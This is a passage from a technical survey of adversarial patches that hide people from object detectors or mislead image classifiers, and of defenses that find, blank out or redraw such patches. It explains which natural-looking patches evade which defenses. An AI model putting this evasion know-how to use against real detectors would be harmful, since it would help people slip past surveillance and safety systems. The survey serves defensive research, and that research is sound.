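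The patches that fooled the classifier more often escaped detection less often. At the best setting, only about 10% of the images did both. This is good evidence of a trade-off for the kind of patch tested, but it does not prove that salient regions are always detected. An attacker with a better search method might do better, and none of these patches came from an image generator.

The flower patches of Doan and colleagues suggest roughly how SentiNet and Jujutsu would handle natural-looking patches. They optimised one flower to make a classifier output "conch" and pasted it at nine positions on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It succeeded on 91.76% to 96.52% of the images, depending on the position. If SentiNet cut out the whole flower and pasted it onto 100 clean images, the classifier should therefore label more than 90 of them "conch", whereas an ordinary flower raises the error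 rate by only about nine points. Jujutsu should also detect that the label moves with the flower, since the flower works both at the edge of an image and in the centre.

Doan and colleagues did not run this experiment, and the prediction depends on the saliency map finding the flower. The prediction still supports the central argument about universal patches that make a classifier report one chosen class. A natural look hides such a patch from people but does not remove the behaviour that SentiNet and Jujutsu test for.

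The argument is weaker for other attacks. A patch optimised for a single photograph may have no effect on another, and Jujutsu's same-label test would not detect a patch that causes a different error on each image. When a patch covered more than about 35% of the image, Chou and colleagues could also make it transparent enough to avoid a SentiNet alarm while it still fooled the classifier about 90% of the time.

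Hiding attacks, which include GNAP and DM-NAP, are a more serious problem. Grad-CAM explains a class that the model has predicted, but a detector that misses a person makes no prediction there to explain. The patch also produces no wrong label that could reappear when it is pasted onto another image. Because such a patch hides many different people, a defender could paste a suspect region onto photographs of other people and check whether they disappear from the detector's output, but would first need another way to find the region. SentiNet and Jujutsu, as designed, do not make this check.

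### Flower patches against defended networks

Doan and colleagues describe their flowers as highly effective at evading existing defenses, but they did not test them against SentiNet or LGS because earlier work had shown that such defenses usually fail against attackers who know how they work. Instead, they tested two classifiers hardened by adversarial training, in which the training images include adversarial patches. One was DOA (Defense against Occlusion Attacks), and the other was AT-FullLO, whose training also optimised the position of the patch.

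Both classifiers sort small images from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The patches measured 11 by 11 pixels, about 12% of each image, and the flowers and LaVAN patches were meant to make the classifiers report "car". The table shows the percentage of images each one still classified correctly.

| Patch | DOA | AT-FullLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 90.44 |
| Noisy patch from the defense's own code | 80.43 | 72.2 |
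| LaVAN | 84.64 | 78.44 |
| Flower | 13.78 | 11.02 |

When the flower covered about 20% of the image, a size that DOA's developers had reported it could withstand, DOA's accuracy fell to 5.6%.

Doan and colleagues suggest that the flower patches exploit the networks' response to natural features, while adversarial training had prepared the networks only for noisy patches. They expect that training on flowers too would help against them but might not help against other natural objects. The results show that robustness learned from noisy patches can fail almost completely when the patch looks natural, but not whether SentiNet or Jujutsu would catch a flower patch, because the tested networks have no step that looks for a patch.

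It is unclear how much of the drop comes from the patches' natural look. Doan and colleagues did not test ordinary flowers on the hardened networks. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, random flowers covering about 20% of the image raised the error rate from 9.46% to 21.66%, so covering part of the image probably explains only a small part of the damage. Doan and colleagues also do not make clear whether they searched for new flowers against each hardened network. If they did, the test was an adaptive attack, because the hardened network is the whole defense, and the noisy patches may have come from a weaker search in addition to looking different.

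Doan and colleagues also examined four certified models on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, assuming a patch that covers 10% of the image. The best certified only 3.52% of the images. That figure doesn't measure the effect of a natural look, because it would be the same for a noisy patch of that size.

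## Defenses trained to find patches

A defender can train a network to find patches by showing it images that contain them, instead of writing a rule for what a patch looks like. The network learns which features separate a patch from its surroundings, so the defender need not decide in advance whether texture, colour or something else gives a patch away. But what it learns depends on its examples, and the earlier defenses of this kind learned from noisy patches, as did the classifiers that failed against Doan and colleagues' flower patches. A defender can add natural-looking patches to the training images, but the network must then also find natural-looking patches it has not seen and ignore ordinary printed pictures.

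### Marking the patch and blanking it out

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) introduced SAC, which removes patches from an image before an object detector runs. A segmentation network marks the pixels it classifies as part of a patch, and a shape-completion step turns this rough mask into a whole patch shape, which SAC then removes. To make the segmenter harder to fool, Liu and colleagues also train it on inputs optimised against it.

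The completion step is guaranteed to remove the entire patch if the segmenter's mask is within a set Hamming distance of the true mask, meaning that the two differ at no more than that number of pixels. It can do this by covering every possible patch position within that distance of the segmenter's mask, since the true position is one of them.

Suppose a square patch measures 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 pixels. If the segmenter misses 1,500 of them and wrongly marks 300 others, the distance is 1,800. With an allowed distance of 2,000, the completion step covers the whole patch. If the segmenter marks nothing, the distance is 10,000 and the guarantee does not apply. The guarantee therefore covers masks with limited errors but not patches that the segmenter fails to recognise, so SAC is not a certified defense.

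Liu and colleagues report that SAC does not reduce accuracy on clean images and remains robust to strong adaptive attacks, and that it generalises to patch shapes, attack budgets and attack methods absent from training.

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar approach to protect image classifiers, object detectors and video classifiers. A network outputs a mask of suspect pixels, and PatchZero repaints them with the mean pixel value. The protected model needs no retraining. Xu and colleagues train the network in two stages so that it also resists adaptive attacks.

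The approach assumes, as Xu and colleagues state, that patches tend to be "highly textured and different in appearance from natural images". An attacker who uses an image generator tries to make a patch that doesn't fit this description.

### Adding a patch class to the detector

Ji, Feng and colleagues built a defense into the detector in *Adversarial YOLO* (2021). Their Ad-YOLO is a YOLOv2 detector with a "patch" class added to the usual ones, such as "person" and "car". A single run of the network detects both people and patches, with almost no extra computing time.

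Ji and colleagues generated adversarial patches and combined them with the INRIA photographs of pedestrians to make a dataset, Inria-Patch. They trained a detector, Ad-YOLO, on this dataset and two ordinary ones. Under white-box attack, Ad-YOLO reached an AP of 80.31 for people, compared with 33.93 for YOLOv2. On a standard test set without patches, its mAP was 0.70 points lower than YOLOv2's.

Training teaches Ad-YOLO what patches look like and probably also how to recognise people who wear them, and both may improve its results. The AP for people does not separate the two effects, so it does not show how well Ad-YOLO finds patches. A network that had only adapted to the patches in Inria-Patch could also score well.

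### SAC against natural-looking patches

Lin and colleagues put a pretrained SAC in front of YOLOv2 and tested this defense against three patches optimised to attack that detector. They measured performance in mAP, with clean images scoring 100.

| Patch | YOLOv2 alone | YOLOv2 with SAC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, unconstrained | 2.68 | 24.53 | 21.85 |
| GNAP | 12.06 | 16.32 | 4.26 |
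| DM-NAP | 11.62 | 11.62 | 0.00 |

The more natural a patch looked to people in Lin and colleagues' survey, the smaller the gain. For DM-NAP, the mAP was unchanged to two decimal places, as one would expect if the segmenter marked nothing on those images.

SAC also did poorly against the unconstrained patch. In the same set-up, YOLOv2 had an mAP of 75.46 with squares of random noise in place of the patches, which is a rough estimate of what complete removal could achieve. By that standard, SAC recovered about 30% of the mAP lost to the patch by Thys and colleagues and about 7% of the mAP lost to GNAP. The natural look explains at most the difference between those two figures, so something else must explain why SAC recovered so little on the unconstrained patch.

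Lin and colleagues suggest that SAC failed because it was trained on noise patches. To test this, they generated 1,000 of their own diffusion patches, pasted one at random onto each of 10,000 photographs, and continued SAC's training on these images. They report in a supplement that this weakened their attack only slightly.

This result counts against their explanation, because 10,000 new examples should have helped a lot if the only problem were a lack of examples. But it is weak evidence that SAC cannot learn. The developers of an attack have little reason to search for training settings that would defeat it, and one more round of training may not undo what the segmenter learned from noise.

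The supplement also includes example images in which SAC detects and removes GNAP patches, so YOLOv2 finds the pedestrians again. Since SAC raised mAP by only 4.26 points against GNAP, such successes must have been uncommon.

Wang and colleagues, who developed BadPatch, and Yan and colleagues, who developed Diff-NAT, report no tests against defenses. Their results show how well the patches fool undefended detectors, but not whether trained defenses fail on these newer patches.

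Wang and colleagues printed nine BadPatch designs on T-shirts and, with 20 volunteers, took 1,131 photographs in places such as a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall. Their dataset, AdvT-shirt-1K, marks the position of every person and every patch, so a defender can measure how well a patch detector works on real clothing.

### How NAPGuard trains for natural-looking patches

In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a detector specifically for natural-looking patches. They replaced the classes of the object detector YOLOv5 with a single class, "patch", and changed both how the network trains and how it processes images after training.

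Both changes treat an image as a mix of low frequencies, which carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail such as edges and grain. Wu, Wang and colleagues assume that the part of a patch that fools a model lies mainly in the high frequencies, though Zheng and colleagues later disputed this. Wu, Wang and colleagues also observed that a natural-looking patch matches the fine detail of its surroundings more closely than a noisy patch does. A network trained on noisy patches can succeed by detecting regions with unusually strong detail, but this shortcut fails when the patch looks natural.

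The training change removes the shortcut by sharpening the entire image. Wu, Wang and colleagues subtract the Laplacian, which measures how much a pixel differs from its neighbours:

$$G(x)=x-\nabla^2x$$

In the common four-neighbour version, the Laplacian is the sum of the four neighbours minus four times the pixel. A pixel of brightness 120 among neighbours of 100 has a Laplacian of 400 − 480 = −80, so sharpening raises it to 200. Pixels in flat areas stay the same. So fine detail becomes stronger everywhere, and the patch stands out less from its surroundings.

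The network sees each training image in both versions, and an alignment loss penalises any difference between its internal features for the two:

$$L_p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert F(x_i)-F(G(x_i))\big\rVert^2$$

Here $F$ gives the features that the network computes from an image, and $n$ is the number of images. To keep this loss low, the network has to rely on features that survive the sharpening. The full training objective combines it with the ordinary detection loss $L_d$ on both versions:

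$$\min\ (1-\alpha)\,L_d(x)+\alpha\,L_d(G(x))+\beta L_p$$

Wu, Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.4, which gives the sharpened copies slightly less weight than the originals, and $\beta$ to 10.

### Blurring natural detail at inference

The other change applies when the trained detector examines a new image. Its purpose is to weaken the natural features of the scene so that the adversarial pattern stands out. It works in four steps:

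1. Transform the image into its frequency components and keep only those below a cut-off, then transform the result back into an image, $I_{low}$.
2. Compute the mean $\mu_{low}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{low}$ of $I_{low}$, and set a mask $M$ to 1 wherever $|I_{low}|>\mu_{low}+\gamma\sigma_{low}$ and to 0 elsewhere.
3. Blur the original image $I$ slightly with a Gaussian kernel $K$, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of a 3-by-3 block.
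4. Use the blurred version where the mask is 1 and the original everywhere else.

In a formula, with $*$ for the blurring operation, the detector receives:

$$I_s=M\odot(I*K)+(1-M)\odot I$$

With $\gamma=2$, the mask selects pixels where the smoothed image is more than two standard deviations above its mean. By a standard inequality, at most a fifth of the values in any set can lie that far above the mean, so the step leaves at least about 80% of the image unchanged. Taken literally, the rule also selects unusually bright areas, which may not be the ones with the most natural detail.

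The blurring contributed little. On the whole test set, the patch detector without either change scored an AP@0.5 of 76.84. The blurring alone raised it to 77.19, the training change alone to 91.89, and both together to 92.24.

Wu, Wang and colleagues also tried nearly the opposite, leaving the areas with the strongest fine detail alone and blurring the rest, nearly 90% of the image or more. The score rose to 77.20, almost exactly the same gain, so it seems to matter little which regions they blur. The supplement to *NAPGuard* (2024) shows that they chose the blur strength by comparing scores on parts of the test set, which may explain some of the small gain.

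### The GAP dataset and its results

Wu, Wang and colleagues assembled the Generalized Adversarial Patch (GAP) dataset to train and test patch detectors. They made its 9,266 images by pasting 25 patches onto photographs from two public collections. They class 15 of the patches as naturalistic: nine from GNAP, three from DM-NAP and three from LAP, a method that restricts a patch's colours, edges and textures without using an image generator. The other ten patches, including six from T-SEA, come from five attacks that are not designed to make patches look natural. The training set has 5,617 images and the test set 3,649.

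The scores below are AP@0.5 for locating the patch. They do not measure whether a person detector works again once the patch is located. The conspicuous-patch column and the last column are averages over attack methods.

| Patch detector | Trained on GAP | T-SEA | Five conspicuous attacks | GNAP | DM-NAP | LAP | Three naturalistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | 0.00 | 13.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
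| PatchZero | no | 4.08 | 3.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ad-YOLO | yes | 94.79 | 53.14 | 34.04 | 40.51 | 17.74 | 30.76 |
| Plain YOLOv5 | yes | 99.42 | 71.75 | 68.00 | 54.48 | 36.23 | 52.90 |
| NAPGuard | yes | 98.37 | 90.26 | 88.27 | 98.66 | 86.07 | 91.00 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues report an average of 52.09 for the plain detector on naturalistic patches, but their individual scores average 52.90, so they probably swapped two digits.

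Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute SAC's and PatchZero's scores of zero to the patches' natural look, but their comparison does not support this. Both defenses need training images with a label for every pixel, which GAP lacks, so they trained the defenses with the original settings and compared them with detectors that had been trained on GAP. SAC also scored 0.00 on T-SEA, whose patches are conspicuous, so the zeros on natural-looking patches cannot be due to the patches' appearance alone.

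AP understates how well SAC and PatchZero perform, as it did for LGS, because Wu, Wang and colleagues had to draw boxes around the defenses' masks to calculate it. SAC scored only 5.05 on the patch by Thys and colleagues, but in Lin and colleagues' test it raised YOLOv2's mAP by 21.85 points against the same patch.

The comparison between NAPGuard and the plain YOLOv5 detector is much fairer, since both learned from the same images with the same network. NAPGuard scored about 38 points higher on natural-looking patches, which is good evidence that the training method matters. Ad-YOLO also trained on these images, with labels for ordinary objects added, and did worse than the plain detector. Wu, Wang and colleagues think that having to learn many other classes kept it from learning the adversarial patterns accurately.

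How natural a patch looks to people does not predict how hard it is to find. In Lin and colleagues' survey, LAP's patch got almost no votes for "natural", fewer than even the patch by Thys and colleagues. Yet the plain detector did worst at locating LAP patches. It also did worse on a conspicuous patch designed for T-shirts (42.07) than on GNAP or DM-NAP. A patch may be hard to detect because it differs from the patches in training, whether or not a person would call it natural.

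### Patches absent from training

NAPGuard's score of 91.00 would be more impressive if the test patches were new to the detector. GAP is meant to measure generalisation, which implies that some are, but *NAPGuard* does not report how many test patches are absent from training. The images were made from only 25 patches and split 6:4, so a detector could memorise a few of the patches.

Wu, Wang and colleagues sorted the test patches into three levels of difficulty by the plain detector's scores. The plain detector scored 94.75, 62.87 and 27.14 on the three levels, and NAPGuard gained 61.28 points on the hardest. The plain detector's decline from one level to the next therefore follows from the sorting, and any detector with different weaknesses would tend to gain most on the hardest level.

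Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested how well detectors recognize patches they were not trained on. They pasted ten patches onto photographs from two standard collections, ImageNet and COCO, and trained classifiers to decide whether an image contains a patch, but not to locate it. A pretrained network, either VGG16 or a Vision Transformer (ViT), turned each image into a list of features, which a simple classifier used to make the decision.

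In one setting, the test images contained the same patch as the training images. In the other, Kumar and Agarwal trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, and repeated this for each of the ten patches. The table shows average accuracy in percent for the classifier that generalised best, a linear model. Guessing would give about 50% if each test set has equal numbers of clean and patched images.

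| Features | COCO, same patch | COCO, new patches | ImageNet, same patch | ImageNet, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 97.8 | 71.2 | 97.9 | 69.3 |
| ViT | 96.8 | 79.9 | 96.5 | 76.9 |

With ViT features, the error rate on COCO rose from about 3% to about 20%. Accuracy on new patches also varied with the training patch, from 73% to 86%. VGG16 features with an AdaBoost classifier did best on familiar patches, reaching 99.3% on COCO, but this was among the methods that lost the most accuracy on new ones. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such high accuracy "can provide a false sense of security", and the warning also applies to any score on GAP that includes patches from the training set.

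Standard ways of varying the training images, such as randomly changing colour and shape or cutting out parts of the picture, made little difference to accuracy on new patches, which was 83% to 86% with them and 85% without. Adding natural noise to the test images lowered accuracy on new patches by another 5 to 6 points.

The ten patches come from an earlier collection of attacks on image classifiers, and none came from an image generator. They share a method and a general style, so the loss of accuracy here comes from changing the pattern alone. Switching from noisy patches to natural-looking ones would probably lower accuracy further. But a defender would normally train on more than one patch, which should reduce the loss. Kumar and Agarwal's figures are therefore evidence that patch detectors overfit to the patches they were trained on, but they don't show how well NAPGuard would detect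 patches from a new image generator.

### Ordinary printed pictures

When every pasted picture in the training images is adversarial, a network can score well by learning to find any pasted picture, even a harmless one. To test for this, a researcher would have to paste ordinary pictures onto people at the same size and position as the patches and count how often the defense flags them.

None of the published results for these defenses includes a test on harmless printed pictures. Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images. Ji and colleagues did the same with VOC photographs, which may contain some printed clothing but are not a test of it. Wu, Wang and colleagues report results only on images that contain a patch, so their scores reflect false alarms elsewhere in those images but not on harmless printed pictures. The clean images in Kumar and Agarwal's test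 are unaltered photographs, so their classifiers may have learned to recognise anything pasted onto an image. Lin and colleagues had a suitable picture, which they had generated without optimising it against any detector, but they did not run SAC on it.

Such a detector may be unusable if it raises too many false alarms. For example, if 2,000 visitors to a shopping centre each day wore a shirt with a picture on it and one wore an adversarial patch, a detector that flagged 5% of ordinary pictures would raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most one real one.

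False alarms matter less if the defense only blanks out the region before a person detector runs. As controls, Wang and colleagues pasted the unaltered source picture for BadPatch and a plain grey patch onto people. The harmless picture hid people more often than the grey patch did on ten of eleven detectors. On YOLOv5s, it hid them 35.0% of the time, compared with 15.5% for grey. Painting over a harmless picture on a shirt would therefore probably help that detector find the wearer. But if a classifier has to identify the picture itself, such as a road sign, blanking it out would remove the object the classifier was supposed to recognise.

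## Defenses that rebuild the image or probe the detector

A defender who cannot collect examples of every patch can use defenses that, in principle, need none. A model of ordinary images can redraw a scene, and the parts that change most become suspect. A defense can also check whether a region fits its surroundings, or insert a test object and see whether the detector still finds it. But DIFFender and the inserted test objects are each trained on a small number of attacked images, none of them with natural-looking patches.

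### Redrawing the scene with a diffusion model

The simplest way to use a diffusion model as a defense is to add noise to the whole image and let the model remove it, in the hope that the patch disappears with the noise. Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFender*, tried this with an existing method, DiffPure. With little noise the patch survived, and with a lot of noise the scene lost its structure. At about half the maximum noise level, however, the model restored the scene well but not the patch, and its output in the patch region varied strongly from one run to the next. DIFFender uses this variation to find the patch:

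1. Add noise to the image at a ratio of 0.5, where 0 means no noise and 1 the maximum.
2. Remove the noise in a single step, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt.
3. Repeat this three times, average the differences between the two results, and mark the places where the average exceeds a threshold.
4. Smooth and slightly enlarge the marked region, then let the same diffusion model redraw it from its surroundings.

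DIFFender finds the patch with six one-step predictions. Redrawing takes the full sequence of denoising steps, but DIFFender can skip it when it finds no patch. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, describes DIFFender as several times more efficient than DiffPure.

Kang and colleagues also replaced the words of the prompts with learned vectors, which they tuned on eight images attacked with Brown and colleagues' method. On the Inception v3 classifier, this raised accuracy against that attack from 77.9% to 88.3%. Against three other attacks, accuracy rose by only 4 to 6 points.

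DIFFender also marks harmless regions. When Kang and colleagues blanked out the marked region instead of redrawing it, accuracy on clean images was 86.3%, against 91.4% with redrawing and 100% without a defense. Redrawing therefore offsets part of the accuracy loss from false alarms.

Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DisPatch*, redraw the entire image to protect object detectors:

1. Scale the image to 512 by 512 pixels and divide it into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells. Hide every other cell and let a diffusion model fill the gaps.
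2. Do the same with the other half of the cells hidden, and combine the two sets of redrawn cells into a new image $\tilde I$.
3. Measure how much each pixel's colour has changed and smooth the result.
4. Sort the pixels into two groups, little changed and much changed, with k-means, a standard clustering method. Replace the much-changed pixels with their redrawn versions.

If $I$ is the original image and $A$ is 1 for much-changed pixels and 0 elsewhere, the difference map and the output are:

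$$D_{ij}=\lVert I_{ij}-\tilde I_{ij}\rVert_2,\qquad \hat I=A\odot\tilde I+(1-A)\odot I$$

The threshold between the groups depends on the rest of the image. In a hypothetical image, 70% of the pixels show a plain wall, 20% show foliage and 10% show a patch. Redrawing changes the wall by 0.02 and the foliage by 0.10. If it changes the patch by 0.30, k-means groups the wall with the foliage and marks only the patch. If the model redraws the patch more faithfully and changes it by only 0.05, k-means groups the patch with the wall, so DisPatch replaces the foliage and leaves the patch in place.

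K-means always produces two groups, so DisPatch replaces part of every image, and a defender cannot tell from DisPatch alone whether an attack took place. The replacements seem harmless on clean images, where mAP averaged over three detectors rose from 93.9 to 95.1. Ma and colleagues suggest that redrawing makes the images more like the photographs used to train the detectors and the diffusion model.

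DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor with five denoising steps. Using 50 steps increased this to 3.16 seconds without improving the results. Ma and colleagues recommend DisPatch for recorded footage and think the delay could be a problem for uses such as autonomous driving.

### Looking for regions that do not fit

Ma and colleagues describe NutNet as passing blocks of the image through an autoencoder and rejecting those that differ from the autoencoder's training data. The autoencoder learned to reproduce clean images, so it reconstructs unfamiliar blocks badly, and a large error marks a block as suspect. Zheng and colleagues rank NutNet among the faster defenses in their benchmark.

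*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that a patch, whatever it shows, comes from a different source than the rest of the image. It should therefore have little to do with the content around it, and its image quality may also differ. PAD turns these two properties into heat maps.

The map for content uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one window of the image reduces uncertainty about another:

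$$I(A;B)=H(A)-H(A\mid B)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the entropy of window $A$, and $H(A\mid B)$ is the entropy of $A$ that remains when $B$ is known. PAD averages this value over a window's neighbours above, below, left and right.

Jing and colleagues expect a patch to share little information with its neighbours, but their formulas give the highest heat to windows that share the most, and later steps keep the hottest regions. Either the code inverts the map or the signal is not the one they describe. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either window, so a plain wall also scores near zero, and a low score would be a poor signal by itself.

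The map for image quality relies on JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. If a patch and the photograph it is pasted into were saved at different qualities, recompressing the whole image changes the two parts by different amounts. PAD compresses the image at several quality settings and records the squared change at each pixel.

PAD then adds the two maps with equal weight, discards the lowest 80% of values and removes small isolated spots. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network, outlines every region in the image, and PAD paints a region black if the remaining values cover at least half of it. Ma and colleagues found that PAD took more than a minute per image, the slowest time in their comparison.

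The table shows the percentage of patches that each defense at least half covered, averaged over the patches of each kind, on images attacked to fool Faster R-CNN.

| Patches | SAC | Jedi | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three by Thys and colleagues | 35.8 | 32.5 | 78.9 |
| Six GNAP patches | 5.6 | 33.1 | 65.9 |

Jedi scores about the same whether or not the patches look natural, which fits its reliance on entropy, but it finds only a third of either kind. SAC finds almost no GNAP patches. PAD finds most of them, but its score ranges from 31.2% to 81.5% depending on the patch.

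These results come from patches pasted in digitally, which favours PAD's quality signal. A printed patch goes through the same camera and compression as the rest of the scene, which Jing and colleagues say may weaken the signal. In a digital test on three GNAP patches with the detector YOLOv8n, the quality map alone gave an average mAP of 81.2, nearly the same as the full method's 81.9. The mutual-information map alone gave 75.9, still well above Jedi's 65.7. PAD also beat SAC and Jedi on 1,100 photographs of printed patches, but that result combines natural-looking and conspicuous patches.

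### Would a diffusion model leave a generated patch unchanged?

If a patch comes from an image generator, a diffusion model trained on similar pictures might redraw it almost unchanged, and DIFFender and DisPatch would then miss it. By the same argument, NutNet's autoencoder should reconstruct the patch well.

One reason to doubt this is that a picture can be ordinary in itself but out of place. Kang and colleagues suggest that diffusion models fail to restore patches either because the pattern is more complex than anything in real photographs or because the patch is a meaningful sticker in an unsuitable place. The second explanation could also apply to generated pictures, though it seems weaker for pictures on T-shirts, which are common in photographs.

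With half the cells hidden, DisPatch's model fills in the missing parts of a printed dog from the visible ones. The fur it draws may look convincing but differ from the original at nearly every pixel, so DisPatch would still mark the region and replace the details that fooled the detector. An autoencoder, by contrast, receives the block itself and only has to copy it, which is much easier if the block shows ordinary fur.

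A generated patch may be less natural than expected, because the latent codes for GNAP could move far outside the generator's training range.

Ma and colleagues optimised GNAP patches and patches made with Thys and colleagues' method against each of three detectors (YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR), using the same patch size for both. The table shows mAP@0.5 averaged over the detectors and the share of the patch's damage that each defense undid, both calculated from the published results. Without a patch or a defense, mAP was 93.9.

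| Defense | Thys and colleagues' patch | GNAP | Damage undone, Thys and colleagues' patch | Damage undone, GNAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 76.6 | – | – |
| Jedi | 81.6 | 81.4 | 68% | 28% |
| NutNet | 84.0 | 79.8 | 74% | 19% |
| PAD | 87.1 | 86.9 | 82% | 59% |
| DisPatch | 92.2 | 89.0 | 96% | 72% |

NutNet undid about three quarters of the damage from the conspicuous patch but only a fifth from GNAP, as one would expect if an autoencoder reconstructs natural-looking blocks well. In one of Ma and colleagues' example images, NutNet failed to find the GNAP patches. DisPatch lost less of its effectiveness against GNAP, so its diffusion model did not leave these patches unchanged.

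The shares somewhat understate the defenses' performance on GNAP, because part of any patch's damage comes from covering the person, and that part makes up more of the total when the patch is weak. But covering the person cannot explain why detection with DisPatch was worse under GNAP than under a conspicuous patch of the same size. The natural look therefore weakened DisPatch by about three points of mAP.

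Kang and colleagues tested DIFFender against RHDE, an attack on classifiers that uses a different kind of natural-looking patch. RHDE uses real stickers, such as cartoon stickers, and searches only for the position where a sticker does the most harm. GDPA, another attack, optimises both the pattern of a patch and its position. The table gives the percentage of 512 images classified correctly under attack. The classifiers recognise all 512 when there is no attack.

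| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v3 with DIFFender | Swin-S | Swin-S with DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 0.0 | 88.3 | 1.6 | 94.5 |
| LaVAN | 8.2 | 71.9 | 3.5 | 85.9 |
| GDPA | 64.8 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 82.4 |
| Real stickers (RHDE) | 39.8 | 53.5 | 51.6 | 70.3 |

DIFFender undid 23% of the damage from the stickers on Inception v3 and 39% on Swin-S, far less than it undid for LaVAN and the attack by Brown and colleagues. The stickers' natural look may not be the cause, because DIFFender also did poorly against GDPA's optimised patterns, undoing 29% and 20% of the damage. GDPA and RHDE both choose the position of the patch, so they can cover the part of the object that the classifier needs. A diffusion model can fill in that part plausibly but cannot recover what was there. On Swin-S, the much simpler LGS reached 69.1% accuracy against the stickers, classifying only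 six fewer images correctly than DIFFender.

These comparisons omit the hardest case, a patch drawn by a diffusion model, such as DM-NAP, which should be harder for a diffusion-based defense to distinguish from an ordinary picture. Ma and colleagues took their natural-looking patches from Hu and colleagues' GAN method, as did Jing and colleagues, while Kang and colleagues used stickers. Ma and colleagues also optimised patches so that the defense's diffusion model would change them less. DisPatch then marked less of each patch, but the patches also became worse at hiding people.

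### Inserting test objects into the scene

SentiNet and Jujutsu, as designed, do not detect hiding attacks. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to test for them. A patch that hides a person usually leaves some trace of them in the detector's output, as boxes with scores too low for the detector to report. These boxes show where to look.

Feng and colleagues place their own optimised images, which they call defensive patches, at or near the weak boxes. One type is the canary, a picture of an object such as a zebra. They optimise it so that the detector finds it in clean images but misses it when an adversarial patch is nearby:

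$$L_{canary}=\lambda_c L_{benign}-L_{adv}$$

$L_{benign}$ and $L_{adv}$ measure how badly the detector recognises the canary in clean and attacked images, respectively. Setting $\lambda_c$ to 2 keeps the canary from becoming so fragile that the detector also misses it in clean images.

The other type, the woodpecker, starts as random noise, which Feng and colleagues optimise so that the detector finds the hidden person again and still finds people in clean images. Its effect comes from its content, because blank, black, grey and noisy squares in the same place did not bring the person back, and the woodpecker could do so without overlapping the adversarial patch.

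To check an image, the defense works as follows:

1. Run the detector and collect boxes whose scores are below the reporting threshold but above a lower limit, 0.05 for the YOLO detectors. If there are none, treat the image as clean.
2. Insert a canary at each remaining box and run the detector again. If it misses any canary, raise an alarm.
3. Otherwise, insert woodpeckers in place of the canaries and run the detector once more. Raise an alarm if a new person appears.

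The canary and the woodpecker also work separately. Feng and colleagues can randomly vary the inserted object and its position to make the test harder to evade. Checking an image takes about 0.1 seconds on an RTX 3090 GPU, and the detector needs no changes.

This test relies on the disturbance that the patch causes in the detector, so a natural look should matter little. Unlike Jujutsu's test, it should also work for a patch that the attacker optimised for a single photograph. On 100 such images, canary and woodpecker together made no errors.

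### Results on naturalistic patches

Feng and colleagues report F1 scores for deciding whether an image contains an attack. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of attacks detected:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a test contains as many clean images as attacked ones, a defense that raises an alarm on every image has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. A defense that never catches an attack has an F1 of 0.

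The table shows all seven tests on patches made with Hu and colleagues' method. UDF adds a trained frame to the image, and DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are certified defenses. "Pasted" means Feng and colleagues added the patches digitally, and "printed" means they photographed people holding printed patches.

| Defense | YOLOv2, pasted | YOLOv2, printed | YOLOv4, pasted | YOLOR, pasted | YOLOv8, pasted | Faster R-CNN, pasted | Faster R-CNN, printed |
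|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with patches | 587 | 280 | 114 | 75 | 424 | 152 | 280 |
| LGS | 0.665 | 0.181 | 0.682 | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.164 | 0.545 |
| UDF | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.670 | 0.619 | 0.661 | 0.447 | 0.873 |
| DetectorGuard | 0.519 | 0.431 | 0.201 | 0.294 | 0.846 | 0.389 | 0.409 |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.653 | 0.903 | 0.711 | 0.746 | 0.566 | 0.718 | 0.958 |
| SAC | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0.314 | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
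| Canary | 0.932 | 0.993 | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.871 | 0.865 | 0.995 |
| Woodpecker | 0.878 | 0.927 | 0.840 | 0.707 | 0.850 | 0.778 | 0.796 |
| Canary and woodpecker | 0.934 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.911 | 0.873 | 0.995 |

Canary and woodpecker together did best in every test. LGS scored below 0.667 in six of the seven tests. ObjectSeeker scored high on printed patches but raised false alarms on 28.2% of clean images across the study.

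As on the GAP dataset, SAC's scores of zero are weak evidence about natural-looking patches. Feng and colleagues retrained SAC on patches made with the method of Thys and colleagues and with TC-EGA, an attack that covers clothing with an adversarial texture. SAC scored 0.952 on pasted patches of the Thys type against YOLOv2, but 0.000 on photographs of printed ones, which are just as conspicuous.

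The table does not show a consistent effect of a natural look on LGS. The 0.181 for LGS looks like such an effect, since LGS scored 0.841 on the printed patches of Thys and colleagues in the same set-up. On Faster R-CNN, however, the pattern is reversed, with 0.545 for printed naturalistic patches and 0.188 for printed TC-EGA textures.

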